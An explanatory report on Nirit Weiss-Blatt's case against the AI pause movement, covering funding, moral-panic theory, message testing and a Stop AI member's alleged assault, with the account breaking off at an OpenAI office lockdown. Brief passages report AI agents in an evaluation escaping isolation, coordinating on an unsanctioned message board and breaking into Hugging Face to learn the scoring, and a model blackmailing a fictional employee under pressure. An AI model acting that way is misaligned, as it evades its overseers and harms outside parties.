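# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's case against PauseAI and Stop AI, and the activists' replies

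## Who Nirit Weiss-Blatt is and what she says about the pause movement

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how the press covers technology. Since 2023, much of her writing has been about the campaign against advanced AI. Its supporters think future AI systems could cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, which they call existential risk, and they want governments to stop companies from building such systems. Weiss-Blatt considers the campaign a moral panic, a sociological term for public alarm that is out of proportion to the actual threat and directed at a supposed culprit. She also says that a few rich donors funded the campaign and that its talk of extinction can push followers towards violence.

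Weiss-Blatt began in technology public relations in 2005 and later became a technology journalist and deputy editor, according to the catalogue entry for her book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021). The magazine Freethink also lists a research fellowship at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School. "Techlash" means the backlash against large technology companies, and the book traces how coverage of them shifted from enthusiasm about product launches to steady suspicion. When the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2021) interviewed her about the book, the hosts asked whether pack journalism had caused the shift or whether the companies had contributed to it with predictable formulas for handling a scandal.

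She then applied this framework to AI, writing in her newsletter, AI Panic, on the technology blog Techdirt and, more recently, in Freethink and the British magazine UnHerd. The pieces most relevant to this report are *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a film review, and *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026), an essay for UnHerd. She has also warned about deepfakes, bias and cybersecurity, and she tells reporters to distrust the boasts of tech founders as much as the accusations of their critics.

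### The donors and the groups

Many of her articles are about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and part of which prioritizes existential risk. In a hostile history for Techdirt, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she dates its formal start to February 2012 and argues that its leaders planned from the first day to attract recruits with malaria nets and then steer them towards AI. Her evidence is old forum posts, some of them damaging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, wrote in 2013 that the rest of EA mattered to him only as a way to bring people into "the actual plot". But other EA figures in the same collection disagreed about how prominent AI should be, and in 2019 a community website advised members to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would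 not feel misled. The posts are good evidence that leaders managed the movement's image, but she does not prove that they planned to deceive recruits from the outset.

She repeatedly writes about three funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly distributes money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, published the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It is also PauseAI's largest donor.

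PauseAI started in Utrecht in May 2023. Its *FAQ* describes it as a community of volunteers coordinated by a non-profit. It wants an international treaty to stop the development of the largest general-purpose systems, or "frontier models", until developers know how to make them provably safe and keep them under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. The group lobbies, informs the public and protests peacefully. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which is a legally separate organisation.

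Stop AI is a separate, much smaller group that activists founded in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Its members practise non-violent civil disobedience, and have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest for it. They want a permanent ban rather than the pause that PauseAI seeks. The group proposed life imprisonment for anyone who broke a cap of 10²⁵ computing operations on neural networks, but later deleted the proposal. Most of this description comes from Weiss-Blatt, who is a critic of the group. In December 2025, however, she wrote that Stop AI, unlike most organisations in the field, runs on volunteers and is outside the billionaires' network, and she told readers not to confuse it with PauseAI.

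### Three claims in one

Weiss-Blatt tends to make several claims together that are easier to judge separately. She says that a credulous press spread alarm out of proportion to the danger, that donors built the movement, and that its rhetoric radicalises people, leading some to accept or use violence. Who funded a warning doesn't determine whether it is correct, and people can turn violent over a real danger. The claims about donors and rhetoric also don't always apply to the same group. By her own account, Stop AI, whose language worried her most in 2025, had no money from the donors she blames.

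Weiss-Blatt argues that editors have an incentive to commission alarming stories about AI because those stories attract readers. In her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she reported that a Guardian article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case counterpart, and that an essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. She asks reporters to find out who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. This is sound advice, though a reader can know who funded a forecast without knowing whether it is right. The journalist Karen Hao, one of her interviewees, gave the simpler explanation that coverage of AI is more extreme in tone because its implications are more extreme than those of social media. Some of the coverage was also positive. In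 a March 2023 guide to AI headlines, Weiss-Blatt cited research that put "helping hand" and "social progress" among the most common ways to frame AI, along with Frankenstein's monster.

She wrote in 2024 that a few EA billionaires were the financial backers of what she called a "top-down movement". Presenting such a movement as a spontaneous popular one is usually called astroturfing.

The claim about radicalisation is that if everyone is about to die, almost any act can look like a small sacrifice. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, saw the same problem in a video by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who tells viewers that they should panic and then advises them to call their representatives, protest and donate. Foster found this advice absurdly passive given the threat. Her reaction makes it plausible that the message could radicalise people, but whether anyone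 actually follows its logic to violence has to be judged case by case.

### From 2023 to the UnHerd essay

She calls the people she criticises "AI doomers", but her use of the term has changed. In April 2023, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she gave a checklist: a doomer makes up fake scenarios, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction and wants money to save everyone else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, did not meet these criteria. By October 2026 she was using the term for anyone who believes that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction. The newer definition includes far more people, among them staff at the leading AI companies, and no longer requires a doomer to be wrong.

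*2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, also written for Techdirt, begins with newspapers competing over strange chatbot conversations and ends with politicians discussing moratoriums. In between, it covers the FLI letter, a second open letter in which the Center for AI Safety ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a TIME cover with the words "The End of Humanity". She saw a "well-oiled" machine and half a billion dollars of EA money behind all of this. She conceded that many signatories of the FLI letter did not believe in existential risk and signed to draw attention to other worries.

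In April 2026, Weiss-Blatt reviewed *The AI Doc*, a film in which the director Daniel Roher, about to become a father, asks experts whether AI will end the world. She objects that he presents people like Yudkowsky alongside established scientists and doesn't challenge their claims. One of her corrections is fair and useful. When an interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee, she replies that the researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure to get that result. Her reply to the activist Connor Leahy is weaker. He says that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, and she lists laws that already apply to AI, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination. But these laws mostly cover what companies do with a system, and Leahy was talking about whether they may build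 it.

In the UnHerd essay of 23 October 2026, she turned to what these people would do with power. She had complained since 2023 of plans to "surveil and criminalize" AI development, and her central charge was now that the policies are authoritarian, even totalitarian. She starts with a 2019 talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless, but a black one would ruin civilisation, and Bostrom mused that only constant surveillance of everybody could prevent someone from drawing it. She then moves to MIRI, which is the essay's main target, rather than the protest groups.

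MIRI believes that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in every respect, would kill everyone, and wants a worldwide ban on developing it. In June its governance team published a catalogue of 28 ways to check that nobody was breaking such a ban, including polygraphs, sting operations, inspections and monitoring of what users type into AI systems. Weiss-Blatt reads it as a plan for unprecedented state oversight, under which researchers would never know which colleague was an informant. She doesn't mention that the catalogue lists options and doesn't call for using all 28. Her underlying point still holds, because a ban on research needs some way to catch people who do it in secret. It also applies to PauseAI, whose *FAQ* calls for a treaty with "sufficient enforcement mechanisms" without specifying them.

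### Does "moral panic" fit?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term "moral panic" its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In Cohen's account, people come to see some group or condition as a threat to society's values, and the media present it in a stylised way. Editors and politicians take moral positions, experts offer solutions, and the alarm then fades or leads to new laws. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda developed this into five criteria in *Moral Panics* (1994): concern, hostility towards a culprit, a fair measure of agreement that the threat is real, disproportion, and volatility, meaning that panics flare up and subside quickly.

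Concern is easy to establish. Volatility fits reasonably well, since Weiss-Blatt wrote that the alarm peaked and then fell during 2024. It rose again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The core of the movement has been more constant, since some of its members have issued the same warning for over two decades. Hostility is uneven, as Stop AI accuses OpenAI of attempted murder while PauseAI applauds the company for acknowledging the risk of extinction. Unlike OpenAI, Cohen's culprits were also teenagers with little power to answer back.

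The criterion of agreement is awkward for her. The newsletter directory Reletter lists an issue of her newsletter, AI Panic, with the headline that the public "Isn't Concerned or Mobilized" by doomsday warnings. If that is so, the panic has been confined to journalists, politicians and the activists. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for panics that elites or interest groups drive, and the panic she describes would have to be one of those.

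Her case then depends on the alarm being out of proportion to the danger. The main objection is that calling the alarm a panic assumes the danger is small, which is the point in dispute. Her 2023 checklist included that assumption in its definition of a doomer. She makes it again in the film review, where she defines false balance as treating two views as equal when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. Sheldon Ungar raised the general problem in *Moral Panic versus the Risk Society* (2001), arguing that experts cannot settle how large nuclear or environmental threats are, so nobody has a fixed measure for judging whether alarm about them is disproportionate.

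Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested some practical signs, including exaggerated figures, and Weiss-Blatt has a good example. In 2023 campaigners often repeated that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction. She checked the data from the survey behind the claim and found that only 149 of the 738 respondents had answered the extinction question, and 81 of those had given 10 per cent or more. The campaigners had overstated what they knew. Katja Grace and colleagues later got similar answers from a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These are opinions and might all be wrong, but they make it hard to describe the fear as a fringe view.

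Another sign is that existential risk from AI gets attention that a comparable harm does not. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calculated that the half-billion dollars spent on existential risk could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. (*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.) The comparison is strong if the chance of extinction is negligible, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance would change the result, so the argument depends on the disputed probability.

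Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Weiss-Blatt had called the campaigners' fears "made-up risks" in 2023, but this was a small instance of the loss of control they predict, because many AI systems acted together against a real company without permission. Still, it was no worse than a computer intrusion, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Weiss-Blatt places such incidents among the tangible dangers of cybercrime, and complains in the UnHerd essay that this one sent talk of extinction "into overdrive". She prefers an example from October,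 when security experts used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, which gave defenders a chance to repair them.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a system act as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. A company that delays its own work while competing with others probably believes in the danger to some degree. But Anthropic did not give up much, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

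The best evidence for disproportion is older. Stop AI's first website warned of doom from any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, and the Center for AI Safety once proposed a ban on open-source models above the same threshold. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, passed that threshold in 2023, and no catastrophe followed. A legal limit can be a precaution rather than a forecast, and PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it does not consider current models an existential threat. Still, some campaigners set the danger threshold far too low, and Weiss-Blatt was right to record this. Their mistake does not show at what level models become dangerous, or whether such a level exists.

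Other commentators disagree about the same events. Lind (2026) used the language of panic in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, published in UnHerd a month before Weiss-Blatt's essay. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded from the year's reports that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

### Did the AI companies start it?

A rival explanation for the alarm is that AI companies spread it themselves, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound worth buying. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the extinction story. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that this story draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Weiss-Blatt made a version of the argument in 2023, when she named OpenAI's chief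 executive, Sam Altman, as her first example of "AI Panic Marketing".

PauseAI replies that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others were warning about AI from the early 2000s, when they had no AI to sell. Altman wrote about the risk in a 2015 post, before founding OpenAI, but the group says he hardly mentioned it again. When he was asked about the post in a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, he talked about jobs. It says OpenAI first raised existential risk on 22 May, after the scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about it and PauseAI had announced its first protest. The group adds that companies that want customers normally play down the risks of their products.

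The chronology correctly identifies where the idea came from, but it is wrong that OpenAI was silent. By mid-April 2023, Weiss-Blatt was already quoting Altman's remark that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Some testimony about motive has since come from inside. In a resignation statement reproduced in Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. This is one former employee's word, and Solnit noted that some people suspected a publicity stunt anyway.

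PauseAI's answer is weaker against Weiss-Blatt than against Ball, because she never put most of the blame on the companies. She wrote in 2023 that Altman at least had actual products to promote. She thought worse of people "whose AI panic is their product", who make a career and an income from the warnings, and having no AI to sell does not answer that criticism.

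## Who pays for the pause movement

Weiss-Blatt accused campaigners of making a living from panic, and also tried to add up how much money they had received and from whom. Her 2023 review for Techdirt counted half a billion dollars in grants since 2014. She used data that EA organisations publish on their websites, plus two sites that collect such data, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Smaller amounts came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from EA supporters, and the FTX Future Fund. FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud.

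Her count left out grants for more immediate problems such as AI's effects on jobs, privacy and disinformation, which makes it a better measure of existential-risk funding. But it doesn't separate campaigning from research, so a grant to a mathematician who studies how to keep AI systems under control counts the same as a grant to a lobbyist. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, puts Open Philanthropy's support for alignment research at $336 million. A large part of the money evidently went to technical work, though the exact share can't be found by subtracting one figure from the other because they may not cover the same years.

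Weiss-Blatt later gave a figure of more than $1 billion, which she explained in a post on X that the link collection *Test Information Space* reproduces. Two summaries of the public data had come to $500 million and $883 million, but neither included $665 million belonging to FLI. By adding it, she got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received the $665 million in 2021 as a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt's total adds money that one organisation received to grants that others paid out. FLI also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* record $45.2 million in contributions that year and only $5.7 million in total assets at year's end, although related organisations may hold more. "Over $1 billion" is a reasonable estimate of what rich donors have committed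 to the cause, broadly defined, but it greatly overstates spending on public persuasion.

### David Sacks and "manufactured" distrust

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

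Open Philanthropy rejected the motive that Sacks gave for the spending but did not dispute the amount. A spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that AI could speed up science and economic growth, but that it also posed "some unprecedented risks", as leaders across the political spectrum agreed. The organisation said it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks.

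Weiss-Blatt mainly claims that donors built a network of organisations and gained influence over politicians and the press. In Techdirt's *2024*, she named Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the network's main backers. Sacks, who used her as a source, also went further than she did by claiming that the network had changed what ordinary Americans think, which is much harder to establish.

Decent evidence supports her version. Weiss-Blatt noted in her review of *The AI Doc* that the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris appears in the film, received $500,000 from FLI for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among existential-risk groups. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* adds a case from journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and other outlets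 and pays their salaries with money from Open Philanthropy, FLI, SFF and an EA fund. Showing that this changed the coverage would require comparing the fellows' stories with what the same newsrooms would otherwise have printed. But an editor who prints a fellow's story about existential risk should tell readers who pays the fellow.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog about EA, told Roytburg that the landscape was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks believed. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes hundreds of entities, among them university labs and blogs, and their shared vocabulary does not prove that they coordinate. The FLI grant suggests that at least one donor wanted them to coordinate more.

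Adelstein also said that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". This is correct, but funding does affect independence. If one foundation pays for forty of the fifty organisations that issue a warning, a politician who hears from all fifty is not hearing fifty independent judgements. A grantee may keep quiet about doubts that would annoy the donor, and a donor can choose which of several sincere opinions gets money for staff and publicity. So the number of groups saying something may be poor evidence for it.

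The second open letter of 2023 shows the limits of arguing from funding. Weiss-Blatt reported that the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, got over 90 per cent of its funds from Open Philanthropy. That helps explain why the letter existed and was so well publicised, but not why Geoffrey Hinton signed it after giving up his job at Google. Whether he was right depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, and grant records contain no evidence about either. The same goes for Sacks. His investment firm gives him a reason to want light regulation, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't refute them.

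### Testing the message

In 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote a two-part series about how campaigners choose their words, which Ben's Bites summarises in *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*. Two small groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, used surveys to find out which descriptions of AI best persuaded people that it could cause extinction, and broke the results down by age, gender and politics. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. The groups also proposed policies to governments, such as a ban on training systems above a certain amount of computing power, and Weiss-Blatt expected them to focus next on the British government's AI Safety Summit.

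The Existential Risk Observatory and the Campaign for AI Safety both have links to PauseAI. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists Otto Barten, who founded the Observatory, as the unpaid secretary of its board. The Campaign's link is less well documented. Nik Samoylov, who appears to have started it, also founded Conjointly, an Australian company that sells survey tools and is one of PauseAI's largest donors. These overlaps of people and money in a small field do not show that PauseAI ordered the surveys or used the results.

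Political parties, charities and companies routinely test their messages. This becomes dishonest when campaigners use the results to say things they don't believe, and none of Weiss-Blatt's examples shows that happening. But some of the alarm in 2023 did come from people who had measured which words would cause it, as her examples show, and that is useful to know when reading their press releases.

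*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) later tested messages on 1,063 people, with results that are awkward for both sides. It concluded that years of talk about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, and suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health did better. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want more public pressure on AI companies, so they had no motive to report that extinction was a weak message.

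Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a similar exercise in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal focus groups reacted to messages about AI risk. The version that worked with all the groups began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered the break-in at Hugging Face, and only then raised future catastrophe.

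PauseAI has adopted this order. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses worries about employment as "an accessible entry point" to a conversation about extinction. Da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, explain this in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds from mid-2026. The campaign is a mild example of the bait-and-switch that Weiss-Blatt saw in EA, though not a secret one, since its title makes clear that jobs are not the only concern.

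### Who gives to PauseAI

PauseAI publishes a list of its donors, which on 2 December 2025 stated a total of about €715,000 since 2023. FLI had given €422,961, Greg Colbourn €95,000, Conjointly €83,000 and SFF €9,463. Open Philanthropy had given nothing. The individual entries add up to about €718,000, slightly more than the stated total, so they leave no measurable share for small donors.

FLI provided about 59 per cent of the money, so whether PauseAI is mainly EA-funded depends on how one classifies FLI. Donors with clear links to EA provided about 22 per cent: Colbourn, who founded a hostel in Blackpool for people doing EA work; SFF; the funding platform Manifund; and Lightspeed Grants, a programme backed by Tallinn that appears twice on the list. Including FLI brings the share to 81 per cent.

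There are arguments for either figure. Tallinn co-founded FLI, and Weiss-Blatt includes FLI's money in her EA total. But in 2023 she wrote that nearly 90 per cent of FLI's funds came from Elon Musk, and the $665 million she added later came from Buterin. Open Philanthropy lists only six grants to FLI up to 2020, worth about $1.9 million in total, including one of $1,186,000 for reducing risks from AI. FLI seems to be a separate source of money, run by people who share EA's worries about AI and know many of the same people. That makes 22 per cent the better figure for EA's share, though it doesn't show how few donors there are. Weiss-Blatt is right that a handful of rich people and institutions pay for PauseAI, but her case is weaker if she attributes its funding to Moskovitz.

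PauseAI is vulnerable because it depends on so few donors. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that their money would run out in October 2026. They wanted to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing", and they estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. An organisation so dependent on its main donor has to care what that donor thinks. But FLI and PauseAI both want a pause, so it is hard to tell from outside whether FLI has influenced PauseAI.

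The same post gives PauseAI's total budget since 2023 as less than $600,000, which is lower than the donor list implies. Unspent money could account for some of the difference. In its *Legal Information*, PauseAI committed to publishing its first annual report by mid-2026, covering the period to the end of 2025. Both the budget and the donor total are less than a tenth of one per cent of Weiss-Blatt's billion, so if EA's donors set out to build a mass protest movement, they spent almost nothing on the largest group trying to become one.

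### PauseAI US and Stop AI

Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organisation, PauseAI US, had been active in EA for a decade, first as an organiser at Harvard and then at the research group Rethink Priorities. She says that Open Philanthropy turned her away and, in 2023, gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She now believes that Open Philanthropy was protecting Anthropic's interests. She says that PauseAI US is not an EA organisation and that its mix of donors leaves it freer than charities that rely on Open Philanthropy.

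Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so her suspicion has some basis, but she offers no direct evidence of the motive. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from people working behind the scenes for years, not from "splashy public communications". He also wrote that outsiders can't tell from a rejection why it was made. A funder with those views could easily turn down a protest group without wanting to help Anthropic. Either way, the largest donor in the network Weiss-Blatt describes chose not to fund this part of the pause movement.

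Elmore names the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among her funders. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 for raising public awareness. That is a large amount for a group with three staff, which projected a budget of $440,000 and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. EA supporters also helped her start. She wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 had allowed her to leave her job. The donors were linked to Giving What We Can, an EA organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. She also had a Lightspeed grant. PauseAI US is independent of Open Philanthropy, but it would probably not exist without people from EA.

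None of this applies to Stop AI, as Weiss-Blatt herself pointed out, quoting the group's Twitter account on how little money it had. According to a report in The Register that Techdirt cited, it had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. Its relations with EA were openly hostile. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a Stop AI protester who jumped on stage at an EA conference and called the speaker, the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a murderer.

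### Is it a grassroots movement?

Fortune (2026) called PauseAI "a global grassroots movement" and, in the same passage, named FLI as its largest single funder. Both descriptions can be accurate. People usually object to astroturfing because the funders hide their role and the supposed supporters barely exist. PauseAI publishes its donors' names, so the remaining question is whether it has real supporters.

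By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to da Rui and Fournes. The French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and its own staff. Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years, spent two years on PauseAI full-time without pay. Elmore also gave up a job before she had an organisation. Both were convinced before they were paid, and one would expect the reverse if donors had hired people to be alarmed.

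Volunteers receive small sums. PauseAI appealed for €21,000 to pay at least ten of them €175 a month through 2026. It has also put more than €40,000 into small projects, according to its roadmap, which lists a Google advertising grant worth $10,000 a month. PauseAI has protested outside Google's offices, but Google gives such credits to many charities.

Turnout at PauseAI's protests is less impressive. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when its organiser began working on it nearly full-time in 2025. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London, in what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest to date. But PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and each supplied about half of the marchers, so PauseAI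 brought roughly 150 people in the city where it says it is strongest. PauseAI's global organisation paid all of the British group's costs, about £100,000 a year. When the British group had to start raising its own money, individuals gave about £5,000 in the first weeks.

The global organisation also keeps a good deal of control over its chapters. They use the PauseAI name under a licence it can revoke, and they must follow its shared positions. An online tool lets supporters send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute, so thousands of emails may represent less commitment than they seem to. Da Rui and Fournes defend the central rules as a way to keep out violent factions and stop the message from drifting. Drift is a real possibility, since a founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on their post, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested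 in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

PauseAI is a small movement that depends on large donors. It is not "astroturf", because its volunteers are real and its donors are public. Volunteers do much of the work, but the funding is not "grassroots".

### Did the money change public opinion?

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Sacks is right only if donors produced much of this unease.

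Most spending on mass persuasion came too late to explain the polls that Sacks cited in November 2025, though it may well affect opinion in future. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that for about a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Paying to persuade the public is more recent. ControlAI, a campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It then reached 1.6 million with a single paid collaboration and 1.8 million by sponsoring an episode of the science show SciShow.

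His comparison with China has a similar problem, because the gap between China and the United States looks like part of a wider pattern. A 32-country survey by Ipsos, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. American donors might have had some effect in Europe, where FLI lobbies too, but these regions also differ in income, trust in government and experience of earlier technologies.

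People's fears also don't match the donors' priorities very well. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent over two years, while campaigners were talking about it more. The same post notes that meetings about local data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. Sacks says doomsday warnings explain why Americans distrust AI, but he can't be right if, as Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter claims, those warnings left the public unmoved.

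Extinction may have become a more common worry since then. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The question and the countries differ from those in the Seismic survey, so the two results don't establish a trend. But the poll came after the break-in at Hugging Face, which no donor had arranged. It also came after more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic had signed. Some of Anthropic's founders have long-standing ties to EA, so they are not wholly outside the network Weiss-Blatt describes, but their money comes mainly from selling AI.

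## Stop AI and the disappearance of Sam Kirchner

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after hearing that a co-founder of Stop AI wanted to hurt its employees. Weiss-Blatt had been warning about the group for a year. Stop AI took no money from EA donors, so the case tests her claim about rhetoric separately from her claim about funding.

### From PauseAI to the blockades

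Sam Kirchner, a former electrical technician, moved from Seattle to the Bay Area and began organising protests under the name "No AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. PauseAI US held one protest with him, outside OpenAI, in February 2024. Morgan (2026), in a profile of the movement for UnHerd, writes that Kirchner met Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller from Florida, through PauseAI, and that both wanted to use direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Reichstadter had more experience of civil disobedience. In 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

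In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore says of the two men who founded Stop AI, "I kicked them out." Her organisation says its leaders would not let them do illegal things such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. The men started Stop AI in 2024, modelled it on the British climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and blocked the road and the entrance at OpenAI several times that autumn.

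The blockade that led to a conviction took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat in front of it. Police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were shut, as KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* points out, so the protest can't have interrupted much work. The defendants did not deny what they had done, and told KQED they were going to court to publicise their cause.

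Both founders then lost control of the group. Reichstadter left in August 2025 after internal disputes, according to Morgan, and in September began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. On 28 October the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Hall thought people who are too frightened "just kind of shut down", and he wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did.

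The group got its widest publicity a week later, when an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena to testify at the activists' trial. The office had already tried to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

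### The lockdown

Most of what is known about the following days comes from Stop AI members, especially Hall, the alleged victim. Reporters could not reach Kirchner for comment.

Members say that on Sunday 16 November Kirchner argued with the others about the wording for a demonstration and walked out of the meeting. That evening he allegedly demanded access to the group's funds and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher and one of the organisers, did not see the assault but went with Hall to hospital. Kirchner apologised the next day. Hall says Kirchner also complained that the movement was too slow and said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members say they then called the police and nothing came of it. They dealt with the matter privately for the next few days, and Kirchner agreed to admit publicly what he had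 done.

Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked, with his laptop and phone still there but his bicycle and camping gear gone. They warned the police and the AI companies.

Just before 11 a.m. the police received a 911 call about a man threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post that reproduces Wired's report and the activists' statements, the company told employees to stay inside, to remove their badges when they left and not to wear clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

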